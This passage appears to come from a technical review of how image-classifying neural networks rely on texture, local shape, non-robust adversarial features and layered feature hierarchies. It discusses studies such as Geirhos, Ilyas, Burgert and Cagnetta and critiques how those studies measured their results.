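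The images measure 224 × 224 pixels. A BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% with squares of 33 × 33 pixels and 80.5% with squares of 17 × 17, about the level of AlexNet, the eight-layer network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 93%. Networks of this kind can therefore achieve most of their ImageNet accuracy without using the arrangement of parts beyond 33 pixels.

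That result concerns which features are sufficient, and an ordinary network might still use global shape. Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with VGG-16, a plain convolutional network with 16 layers. They used a texture-synthesis algorithm to scramble photographs while roughly preserving their local statistics. People found the scrambled objects much harder to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Brendel and Bethge also masked several separate patches of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. If a network just adds up local evidence, the effect of masking all the patches together equals the sum of the separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart. It was less true of deeper and more accurate networks, so they combine distant parts more. The scrambling algorithm does not work with those networks, so only VGG-16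 has a result on scrambled images.

Many of the image patches that BagNets rely on contain recognisable fragments of objects, although Geirhos and colleagues treat BagNets as evidence that networks recognise objects by texture. BagNets detect flamingos by their beaks, and they often treat typewriter keys as evidence for a handheld computer. They often identify the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to hold up their catch. A beak is a local shape, so it is more accurate to say that BagNets rely on local features than that they rely on texture.

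### Shape that is present but unused

Networks can learn shape readily when the labels require it. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify images with conflicting shapes and textures, either by shape or by texture. Their fairest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter, because the two cues differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned it faster.

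Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause of texture bias in how networks are usually trained on ImageNet. Standard training uses random crops that may contain as little as 8% of a photograph. Such a crop often cuts off an animal's outline but leaves plenty of its fur. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Random changes to colour, blur and noise also raised shape bias, and their effects were additive. Combining these changes with longer training and crops of at least 64% of the image brought shape bias to 62.2%, without any stylized images. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, which suggests that texture had been helping the network classify them.

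The network's design had much less influence. In tests by Hermann and colleagues, a version of ResNet-50 that used attention over small neighbourhoods instead of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, against 23.2% for a comparable convolutional network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 20.3%.

They then trained linear probes to identify either the shape or the texture of conflict images from the layers of networks trained on ordinary photographs. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, probes identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%. In the corresponding layer of ResNet-50, they identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%. Accuracy for shape fell in later layers. Both networks classified most conflict images by texture, so the shape information they contained had little influence on their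 answers. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) report that convolutional networks learn most of their shape information in the first few passes through the training data and encode it mainly in the last few layers.

The probes do not show whether the layers encode local contours or the shape of the whole object. A probe can correctly identify the shape of a cat with elephant skin from the contour of an ear, even if the layer does not represent the whole animal.

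### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the cue-conflict test favours texture in networks and shape in people. The texture pictures also contain colour and pieces of contour. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture cue for a network that adds up evidence from the whole image. People clicked on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to outlines.

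Burgert and colleagues used a suppression test instead, weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. They suppressed global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs in 16 categories, with the people choosing from a list of written names. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that the people and some of the networks kept.

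| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| Swin (transformer) | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
| CLIP (image–text training) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

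Suppressing local shape reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by far the most, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. But the network lost slightly more accuracy without texture than without global shape. If "shape" means the form of the whole object, as it does in the standard account, these results do not show that the network relies more on shape than on texture.

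The two grids also differ in how many small neighbourhoods they leave intact. Each tile is about 75 pixels wide in the 3 × 3 grid and 37 in the 6 × 6 grid. A square of 33 × 33 pixels, the size that the largest BagNet uses, can sit in 192 × 192 positions in the photograph. Roughly 43% of these lie entirely within one tile of the coarse grid, but only about 2% lie within one tile of the fine grid. The fine shuffle therefore mixes up almost every neighbourhood of that size, and it adds many artificial edges. Even a network that ignored arrangement beyond 33 pixels could do fairly well on the coarse shuffle and badly on the fine one. The 28% is good evidence that the standard ResNet-50 needs intact local neighbourhoods, but it doesn't show which of their properties the network needs.

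Modern training, with more varied image changes and longer schedules, raised the 28% to 62% in a network of the same design. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes, such as masking out squares, resemble the damage done by shuffling, so part of the gain may come from training on similar damage. EfficientNet still kept only 24%, so modern training methods did not help every network.

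The balance also depends on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of data. Removing colour did the most harm on medical images, while networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs. Fields and housing estates look like textures from above, so texture may be the core feature for such tasks.

### Why preference and reliance can differ

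The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network prefers when two cues point to different classes. The network can still rely more on the other cue for its accuracy on ordinary images, where the cues usually agree, and the suppression test measures that reliance.

A network can rely on shape and do without texture when it classifies an ordinary photograph, yet choose texture when the two conflict. For example, a network might add up points of evidence for each class. Cat fur gives 3 points to "cat" and 3 to "fox", because the network doesn't distinguish the two kinds of fur. A cat's outline gives 1 point to "cat", and elephant skin gives 3 to "elephant". An ordinary photograph of a cat then scores 4 for "cat" and 3 for "fox", so the network answers correctly. Without the fur's texture, "cat" still wins by 1 to 0. Without the outline, "cat" and "fox" tie at 3, and the network is right only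 half the time. But when the cat's outline is filled with elephant skin, "elephant" wins by 3 to 1, which counts as a choice of texture.

A cue that wins every conflict between texture and shape may be either redundant or essential when the network classifies ordinary photographs. Measuring which cue wins a conflict cannot replace measuring how much the network depends on each cue in ordinary photographs, or vice versa.

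People retained more accuracy than the standard ResNet-50 whichever cue was suppressed, including global shape. A small loss can mean that a viewer ignores the missing cue or that the viewer can recognise the object from what is left, so this result does not show that people rely less on global shape than the network does. The pattern of losses within one network is more informative than a comparison of different viewers' losses under one suppression.

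### Faults in the conflict images and the score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to both the images and the formula. Many of the conflict images are hard to recognise. When people were asked to name the shape or the texture in a sample of them, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Across many networks, success in naming the shapes in the conflict images correlated with success on simpler edge drawings, but hardly with success on silhouettes. The "shape" in the cue-conflict test may therefore be mostly local contour.

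The shape bias formula discards how often the network recognises either cue. A network whose predictions match the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, as does one whose predictions match the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. For example, Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell how far an image had been rotated, then retrained its final layers to classify objects. Its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for a network trained on labels throughout. But the two networks' predictions matched the shape about equally often, in 14.2% and 13.5% of images. The rotation-trained network scored higher almost entirely because its predictions matched the texture less often, in 29.8% of images rather than 48.2%.

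A third problem is that evaluations usually consider only a few of the 1,000 classes a network can output. If "rabbit" ranks first but is not on the list, the second-ranked class counts as the network's answer. For convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues report average accuracies on the conflict images of 4% for shape and 21% for texture over all classes, against 20% and 30% with the restricted list. By the formula, these averages give a shape bias of 16% over all classes and 40% with the restricted list. The restricted list makes networks look less biased towards texture than they are, so it does not account for the original finding of texture bias.

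Their own benchmark isolates each cue as far as they could. Half of its 6,000 images come from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and half from ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank it gives the correct class among all its classes, so a second place counts as 0.5. Texture accounted for 49% of a standard ResNet-50's total sensitivity, compared with a 77% preference for texture on the conflict images.

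This benchmark measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, not which cue it prefers when the two conflict or how much it relies on each in ordinary images. The even balance also depends on the classes chosen, since the shape and texture classes are different objects and one set may be easier to recognise. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark largely by checking that its results matched their expectations about 32 differently trained ResNet-50s. For example, they expected four kinds of training to increase the preference for shape, and the benchmark showed an increase for all four. These matches give the benchmark some support, but the support would be stronger if there were independent evidence for the expectations.

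The separate scores for shape and texture clear up an apparent contradiction between earlier studies. Studies that trained a single design in different ways had found that networks with a stronger texture preference were more accurate, while studies that compared designs had found that those with a stronger shape preference were. Kim and colleagues reproduced both results with the conflict images. On their own benchmark, networks with a stronger shape preference were more accurate in both settings. Among the ResNet-50s, the more accurate networks were more sensitive to both cues, perhaps because better networks recognise more cues of every kind.

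### Making the suppressions comparable

Burgert and colleagues compared the losses from shuffling tiles with those from smoothing surfaces, but one operation may simply destroy more of what identifies an object. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to put the two on a common scale. They describe each photograph by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its patterns at several scales and find the combinations that best separate the 16 categories in undamaged images. Let J be the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

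SDI = 1 − J(suppressed) / J(clean)

If suppression reduces J from 2.0 to 1.5, the index is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which warps the image. They varied the strength of both and compared accuracy at similar values of the index. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

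Their objection to unmatched comparisons is sound, but something other than the matching may have reversed the result. They also replaced both operations in Burgert and colleagues' main experiment. In a pilot study that used a single setting for each new operation, before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. The new operations differ from the old ones in ways that favour this outcome. Distortion bends contours but leaves them continuous, whereas shuffling tiles cuts them. Gaussian blur also weakens fine contours. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, it preserved 66% of a score for edges and contours, compared with 80% for the edge-preserving filter.

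The scores that Jiang and colleagues use to confirm that distortion suppresses shape are also open to doubt. Distortion reduced one score to 1.5% of its original value, but they also show that shifting an image by five pixels greatly reduces such scores without changing what people see in it. The index is limited too, because it measures damage to hand-designed features, which may miss information that a network depends on. Jiang and colleagues state that their conclusion holds only for the operations, networks, images and features they used. Repeating the index matching with tile shuffling and the edge-preserving filter would separate the effect of the matching from that of the new operations.

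### Local fragments and the role of architecture

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that the design of convolutional networks without feedback connections fundamentally biases them towards texture, and that more data or augmentation will not change this. *Position*, his paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports cue-conflict and suppression experiments with very simple images, in which standard convolutional networks followed texture over global shape when the two competed. According to the paper, the evidence for shape bias typically reflects sensitivity to fragments of contour rather than a representation of how an object's parts relate.

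The point about fragments fits most of the other results. It would explain why networks that recognise the shapes in conflict images also do well on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, and why a standard ResNet-50 is much more accurate on images cut into large shuffled tiles than on those cut into small ones. It also casts doubt on shape-bias scores such as the 81% after stylized training, because a network could score well on conflict images by detecting ears and wheels.

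The claim about architecture is harder to defend. Training greatly changed the measured balance between texture and shape in networks of one design, while replacing convolution with attention changed it little. Kayyam could reply that training only substitutes contour fragments for texture. But Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets on stylized images, and the version with 33-pixel squares reached a top-5 accuracy of 48.9%, against 79.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On ordinary photographs the gap was only about six points. The ResNet-50 can evidently learn to use information from well beyond 33 pixels when training requires it. Because that information might not amount to a full representation of global shape, the result counts against the strongest version of the claim but doesn't refute the weaker one.

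None of the studies denies the original finding that standard convolutional networks usually classify style-transfer images by texture, whereas people classify them by shape. Their results are also consistent with the view that these networks get much of their accuracy from local information and depend less on the arrangement of whole objects than the standard account suggests. Researchers still disagree about whether that local information is better described as texture or as local shape, and about how much training can change the networks' relative reliance on texture and shape. A network that relies on fur to recognise a cat is still using a property of the animal. The results mainly count against the idea that networks recognise objects as arrangements of parts.

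### Vision transformers and vision-language models

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information across them. Attention lets even early layers connect distant parts of an image, so one might expect transformers to rely more on global shape. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images paired with text, and many process the image with a transformer.

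In Burgert and colleagues' suppression tests, the basic vision transformer behaved much like the ResNet-50 with modern training, which suggests that attention alone makes little difference. Swin, a transformer that applies attention within small windows and shifts these windows from layer to layer, was less affected when local shape was suppressed. Kim and colleagues likewise found Swin more sensitive to shape than the basic design. On the conflict images, however, Swin showed a weaker preference for shape than the basic design did.

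Jiang and colleagues compared five transformers with their five convolutional networks. The transformers kept more of their accuracy across most of the blur range, but they had a clear advantage under distortion only when the distortion was severe. At the pilot settings, the transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy under blur, compared with 68% for the convolutional networks. However, one transformer kept 73%, less than the best convolutional network's 75%. The networks also differ in size and training, so the averages don't isolate the effect of architecture.

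The same study tested whether the advantage extends to representations that resemble those in the brain. Jiang and colleagues fitted linear models that used a network's activity for a set of photographs to predict brain activity in eight people looking at the same photographs. They then gave the networks blurred or distorted versions and kept the linear models fixed. The predictions got worse for both families, but less so for transformers. This shows that transformers' representations are more stable under these changes, but not whether shape is the reason.

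CLIP came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' tests, and both kept 76% of their accuracy when local shape was removed. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* describes a 2021 comparison of 52 networks that instead measured preference, using images whose shape and texture conflict. CLIP had a stronger shape bias than earlier networks but was still substantially more biased towards texture than people. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, consistently preferred shape, as did DINOv2, a family of transformers trained on images without labels. Burgert and colleagues suggest that training on text may encourage CLIP to represent what an object is rather than how its surface looks. But their CLIP model has more than three times as many weights as a ResNet-50 and learned from different data,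 so the comparison cannot show that training on text caused the result.

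## Predictive features that people cannot see

People can see fur, outlines and colour, so they can recognise these features when a network relies on them. Networks also respond to patterns that nobody notices. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would still classify them correctly but a network no longer does.

To make an adversarial example, a program uses the same gradient calculation as in training, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels in small steps to raise the score of a wrong class. After each step, it trims the change so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than a set limit. A typical limit is 4/255 of the range between the darkest and brightest values.

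Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they have learned patterns that predict the label. Training rewards any predictive pattern and doesn't favor the ones people recognize, such as a tail or a pair of ears. Before this paper, researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by accidents of the training sample or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

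### Useful and robustly useful features

For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. They scale f so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

E stands for the average over images and labels drawn from the data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the sign of the feature matches the label, so a larger ρ means a closer relation between the two. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

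E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with δ ranging over Δ(x)

Here δ is a change to the pixels, Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes, and inf means taking the most damaging one for each image. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but fails the second even for γ = 0, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class on average.

A simple example shows how a reliable feature can be so easy to reverse. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 0.04 higher or lower depending on the class, in a fixed pattern. Any single number is a weak clue to the class, but a feature that adds up all 3,072, with signs that follow the pattern, identifies the class about 99% of the time. Its ρ is 0.91. Moving every number by 0.08 against the pattern changes this average to −0.91. A second feature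 adds up only 16 numbers, whose averages shift by 0.55. It is equally accurate, but the same attack lowers its average only from 0.91 to 0.78. The attack does far more damage to the first feature because that feature adds up 3,072 small changes instead of 16.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks learn such features from real photographs. They first trained an ordinary network. For each training image, they picked a target class at random and altered the image imperceptibly until the network assigned it to that class. They replaced the image's label with the target class, so an image that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

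In a second version, the original class determined the target, so every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "ship". The table gives percentage accuracy on the ordinary test images for CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
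| Altered images, target fixed by original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. When the targets are random, the visible content of an image is almost unrelated to its new label, so the network has to learn from the alterations. The test images are unaltered, so whatever the network learned from the alterations must also occur in ordinary photographs of the class.

The version with fixed targets is a harder test because the visible content predicts the training label perfectly. A network that relied on that content would call every dog in the test set a cat. The network scored 43.7%, which means it also learned the invisible patterns, even though it could have fitted the training labels without them.

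In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training data. They used a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which a program alters images throughout training to cause errors and the network learns to classify them correctly anyway. For each training image, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same activity in this network's last hidden layer, then gave it the training image's label. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images resisted attacks fairly well. When they built the images with a standard network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on which patterns the training data contain.

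In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets on five sets of medical images. On tissue slides in nine classes, the network trained on relabelled images scored 59%, while guessing would score 11%. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, it scored 82%, while guessing would score 50%.

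### Frequency shortcuts

Cues can also escape notice because they are spread over the whole image. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with its own direction and spatial frequency (how finely it ripples). In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. They trained an 18-layer residual network on ten ImageNet classes, removed one frequency at a time from the test images of a class, and recorded how much the network's error rose. They then kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the error most and deleted the rest from every test image.

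With only the zebra frequencies left, the network still recognised 80% of the zebras, down from 96%. It also labelled 12% of the other images as zebras, up from 0.2%. For container ships, the figures were 54% and 19%. Wang and colleagues treat high recognition combined with many false alarms as a sign of a frequency shortcut. Most classes had no such shortcut, and for six of the ten, recognition fell to 14% or less. A larger network relied less on the zebra frequencies but learned a new shortcut for airliners.

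These results are weaker evidence for invisible features than the relabelling experiment is. The network also classified a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra with 99.8% confidence, but people can see the stripes too. Wang and colleagues say that people would not classify images using only what remains after filtering, but they did not test this on people. Şirin and colleagues call such cues invisible because finding them takes formal tools, yet the low-frequency cues in their study include shading, which people can see. People may just not notice such cues until someone points them out.

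### From imperceptible to uninterpretable

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a network can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as the network relies on non-robust features. They argue that networks do rely on such features, which predict the labels of new images even though an imperceptible change can reverse them. A feature that can be reversed this way must track something people cannot perceive, and people cannot understand a feature without perceiving what it tracks.

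The experiments support the claims that such features exist and that networks use them. How much the networks' accuracy depends on them is less clear. In Mouton and colleagues' study, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 points, depending on the dataset. Some of this loss may come from the difficulty of adversarial training rather than from the missing features.

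A feature that an attacker can reverse may still be one that people can see. In a comment that Ilyas and colleagues discuss, Gabriel Goh pointed out that a useful, non-robust feature could be a mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, non-robust one. For example, a fur detector might also react to a meaningless pattern of noise. Ordinary photographs contain little of this noise, so the detector tracks fur, but an attacker can add the noise and reverse the detector's output. Under the formulas, this detector is non-robust, although people would understand what makes it useful. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the changes made to the relabelled images would then be only meaningless noise, and a network trained on those images could not classify ordinary photographs. This answers the objection as long as the noise has no connection with other useful features.

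People can understand a pattern they cannot see, so the last step, from "imperceptible" to "impossible to understand", does not follow. Nobody could see the pattern in the example with 3,072 numbers, but a short description specifies it completely. Physicists understand infrared light without seeing it. The relabelling experiment does not show whether the patterns in real photographs have short descriptions, because a network can learn from them without anyone identifying them.

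### Objections to the relabelling result

Goh also measured how much visible information leaks into the relabelled images when the targets are random, and found that this leakage could account for only a small amount of test accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others. A new network trained on these examples cannot learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the examples do not exploit non-robust features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them adversarial bugs. Non-robust features therefore explain only some adversarial examples.

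According to a summary in *Natural Jammers* (2026), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns help only networks trained on labels, not those trained in other ways. *Natural Jammers* also reports that non-robust features can mislead standard networks on unaltered photographs, and it identifies a set of ordinary test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones. Neither finding contradicts the relabelling result, since a feature can raise average accuracy for one kind of network and still cause errors on some images.

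Adversarial training also seems to make features more recognisable. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, cite 2019 work by Engstrom and colleagues in which units of adversarially trained networks corresponded to concepts people understand. Mouton and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected the output for a kidney scan. For the adversarially trained network, these pixels lay mostly on relevant anatomy, and the map changed little under attack. The standard network's map looked almost like noise. How interpretable a network's features are therefore depends on how it was trained. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that people who want recognisable features have to build their own notion of similarity into training.

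### Interference as a rival explanation

Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to superposition. Because the directions of different features overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others. Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps with 100 unrelated features by 0.05 each. An attack that raises each unrelated feature by 0.1 raises "cat" by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, although nothing in the image has become more like a cat. On this account, each feature could be perfectly understandable, and the perturbation looks like noise because it combines traces of many unrelated features.

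Gorton and Lewis also use this account to propose another reading of the relabelling experiment. In their reading, the alterations contain interfering combinations of parts of the network that are useful for ordinary images, so training on the alterations passes on some of that usefulness. The reply to Goh does not apply here, because this reading connects the apparent noise with useful features. They did not test it directly.

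In their toy models, which compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them, vulnerability rose with superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. They could not control superposition in an 18-layer residual network, so they used indirect evidence. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately, and they interpret this as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as ordinary images did, but a weaker, single-step attack raised the number by only 2%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that a formula for attacking overlapping features does not establish that superposition is the source of vulnerability.

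In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled the overlap directly. In their artificial task, each input number was evidence for one class, and the correct answer was the class with the largest total. When the network had to represent the classes in a layer with fewer units than classes, attacks succeeded, and their direction closely matched the one predicted from the overlaps. When the layer had as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. The correct answer depended only on the totals, so the attacks worked without any hidden predictive pattern in the data.

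They then put narrow layers into vision transformers. With ten classes squeezed into two units, the overlaps between classes predicted well how an attack affected the other classes (correlation 0.89). With ten units, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. Overlap between classes therefore explains little about attacks on the wider network, although features in earlier layers may overlap too. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. Non-robust features are also sufficient, since the example with 3,072 numbers is vulnerable even though its single feature overlaps with nothing.

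If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should consistently reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on several kinds of network in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many units a layer would need to represent its features without interference. After adversarial training, the estimate rose by up to 100% for two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% for ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. Robustness therefore does not always require less superposition. A weaker version of the explanation remains possible. Gorton and Lewis had already found that networks with equal amounts of superposition differ in vulnerability, and suggested that the arrangement of the overlaps matters.

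In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to combine the two explanations. He gave a toy model 30 strong features to represent robust features and 70 weak ones to represent non-robust features. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tested, leaving fewer features to overlap. But the set-up made this result likely. Strong features were 30 times as large as weak ones, and the attack's size was a tenth of the average size of the whole input. By a rough calculation, the attack could change the input by more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take. The model also only reconstructed its input, so none of its features predicted a label.

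### False features and foreign features

A feature that people do not recognise may still predict well what the network is supposed to detect. Such a feature is called foreign if it keeps predicting the label when conditions change, but people cannot perceive it or have no concept for it. A false feature is a shortcut feature, so it fails when conditions change, whether or not people recognise it. For example, grass is a familiar but false sign of a cow, while an invisible trace left by one hospital's scanner would be both false and unfamiliar.

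The hard case is a medical signal that no clinician has noticed. Suppose a network predicts from lung scans which patients will fall ill within five years, but radiologists see nothing in the same scans. The network relies on a faint grain in the image, which could be an early change in the tissue or could come from a scanner that one hospital uses mainly for its sickest patients. Both would be useful features under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, and a small perturbation might reverse either.

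Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on images altered with noise, blur, compression and similar corruptions. On the tissue slides, the standard network's accuracy fell from 89% to 25%, while the adversarially trained network's fell from 76% to 46%. On X-rays for pneumonia, adversarial training brought no such advantage. These results show that relying on non-robust features is often risky when image quality varies. But a loss of accuracy under blur cannot show that a feature is false, because blur would erase a faint sign of disease as readily as a trace of the scanner. Mouton and colleagues note that they did not test on images from independent sources.

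More informative tests would keep the image quality the same and vary the suspected cause. If the grain comes from the scanner, it should stop predicting illness among patients scanned on a single machine, and at hospitals that assign patients to scanners differently. If it comes from the tissue, it should keep predicting illness in both cases, and tissue samples might reveal what it is. Radiologists don't have to see the grain for these tests to work, but they might learn to see it later, for example in images that exaggerate it.

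## What a feature hierarchy is, and whether image networks build one

The standard account also holds that image networks build complex features, such as ear detectors, out of simple ones, layer by layer.

### Growth, composition and reliance

The idea of a feature hierarchy combines three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others. The first, growth, is that later layers contain more complex features than earlier layers. The second, composition, is that the network computes the complex features from the simpler ones. The third, reliance, is that the complex features determine the network's answer.

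Features can grow more complex with depth even when the later ones are neither built from earlier ones nor used for the output. Suppose each input consists of four digits, a, b, c and d, each either 0 or 1, and the label always equals a. A residual network with three blocks copies a in block 1, computes whether b and c differ in block 2, and computes whether b + c + d is odd in block 3. These features depend on one, two and three digits, so complexity grows with depth. But the residual connections also carry the original digits forward, and block 3 can compute its feature directly from those. If s = b + c + d, then s − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) equals 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even. The network's output depends only on the copy of a.

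Block 3 could also compute its feature in steps, by checking whether the result of block 2 differs from d. For every input, this gives the same value as computing the feature directly, so linear probes would find the same features at the same depths in both networks. Deleting block 2 distinguishes the networks, because block 3 still computes its feature correctly in the direct network but not in the stepwise one. Accuracy stays at 100% in both.

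In a network without residual connections, each layer computes its activity from the layer before, so the layers are composed by design. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that this composition of mathematical functions is no reason to believe that the layers compose meaningful concepts. One of his examples is a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms. Its developers found that the first layer grouped chemical elements by their place in the periodic table, while later layers responded to interactions between elements. They explained this by comparing the network to image classifiers that learn gradually more complex features. Their observation supports the idea that features become more complex in later layers, but it doesn't show that the network derived the interactions from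 the groups.

### Learning data that have a hierarchy

Natural signals seem to have levels, as LeCun and colleagues argued, which is one reason to expect composition. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, tested networks on artificial data whose levels are known exactly. They generated the data with a recipe they call the Random Hierarchy Model.

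The recipe starts from one of n_c class labels. Each class has m interchangeable groups of s high-level features, and the recipe picks one group at random. Each feature in that group has m interchangeable groups of s lower-level features, and the recipe again picks one for each. After L rounds, the resulting string of s^L symbols is the network's input. The rules that assign groups to features are chosen at random and then fixed for the whole dataset, and no group stands for two different features. Groups that stand for the same feature are synonyms. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, compares this to a dog, which has a head and limbs. The head has eyes, a nose and a mouth, and each of these can take several equivalent forms.

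Take n_c = m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, with an alphabet of v = 8 symbols at every level. Each input then has eight symbols. The recipe makes one choice for the class, two at the next level and four at the last, so there are seven choices among eight options. With eight classes, this gives 8 × 8⁷ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, which is every string of eight symbols. Deep networks need far fewer examples to learn the task. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, the number needed to bring the error below a tenth of the error from guessing was close to

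P* ≈ n_c · m^L

Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or about 0.02% of the possible inputs.

A counting argument explains this number. Because the rules are random, a given pair of symbols at the start of the input occurs more often in some classes than in others, and synonymous pairs have the same class frequencies. A network that detects these frequencies can learn to treat synonyms alike. It can then replace each pair with a single symbol, which shortens the input from eight symbols to four, and repeat the process at the next level.

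The network needs enough examples to distinguish these differences from chance. Within one class, three successive choices among eight options determine the pair in the first position. These 8³ = 512 routes lead to 64 possible pairs, or 8 routes per pair on average. If the routes fall at random, the number for a particular pair typically differs from 8 by √8, or about 35%, and this difference is the signal. In a training set of P examples, about P/512 belong to a given class and begin with a given pair. The relative sampling error in that count is 1/√(P/512), which equals the signal when P/512 = 8, so P = 4,096. In general, setting m^L/(mv) equal to P/(n_c·m·v) gives P = n_c·m^L. The derivation assumes that m and n_c are large, so 4,096 is only a rough estimate.

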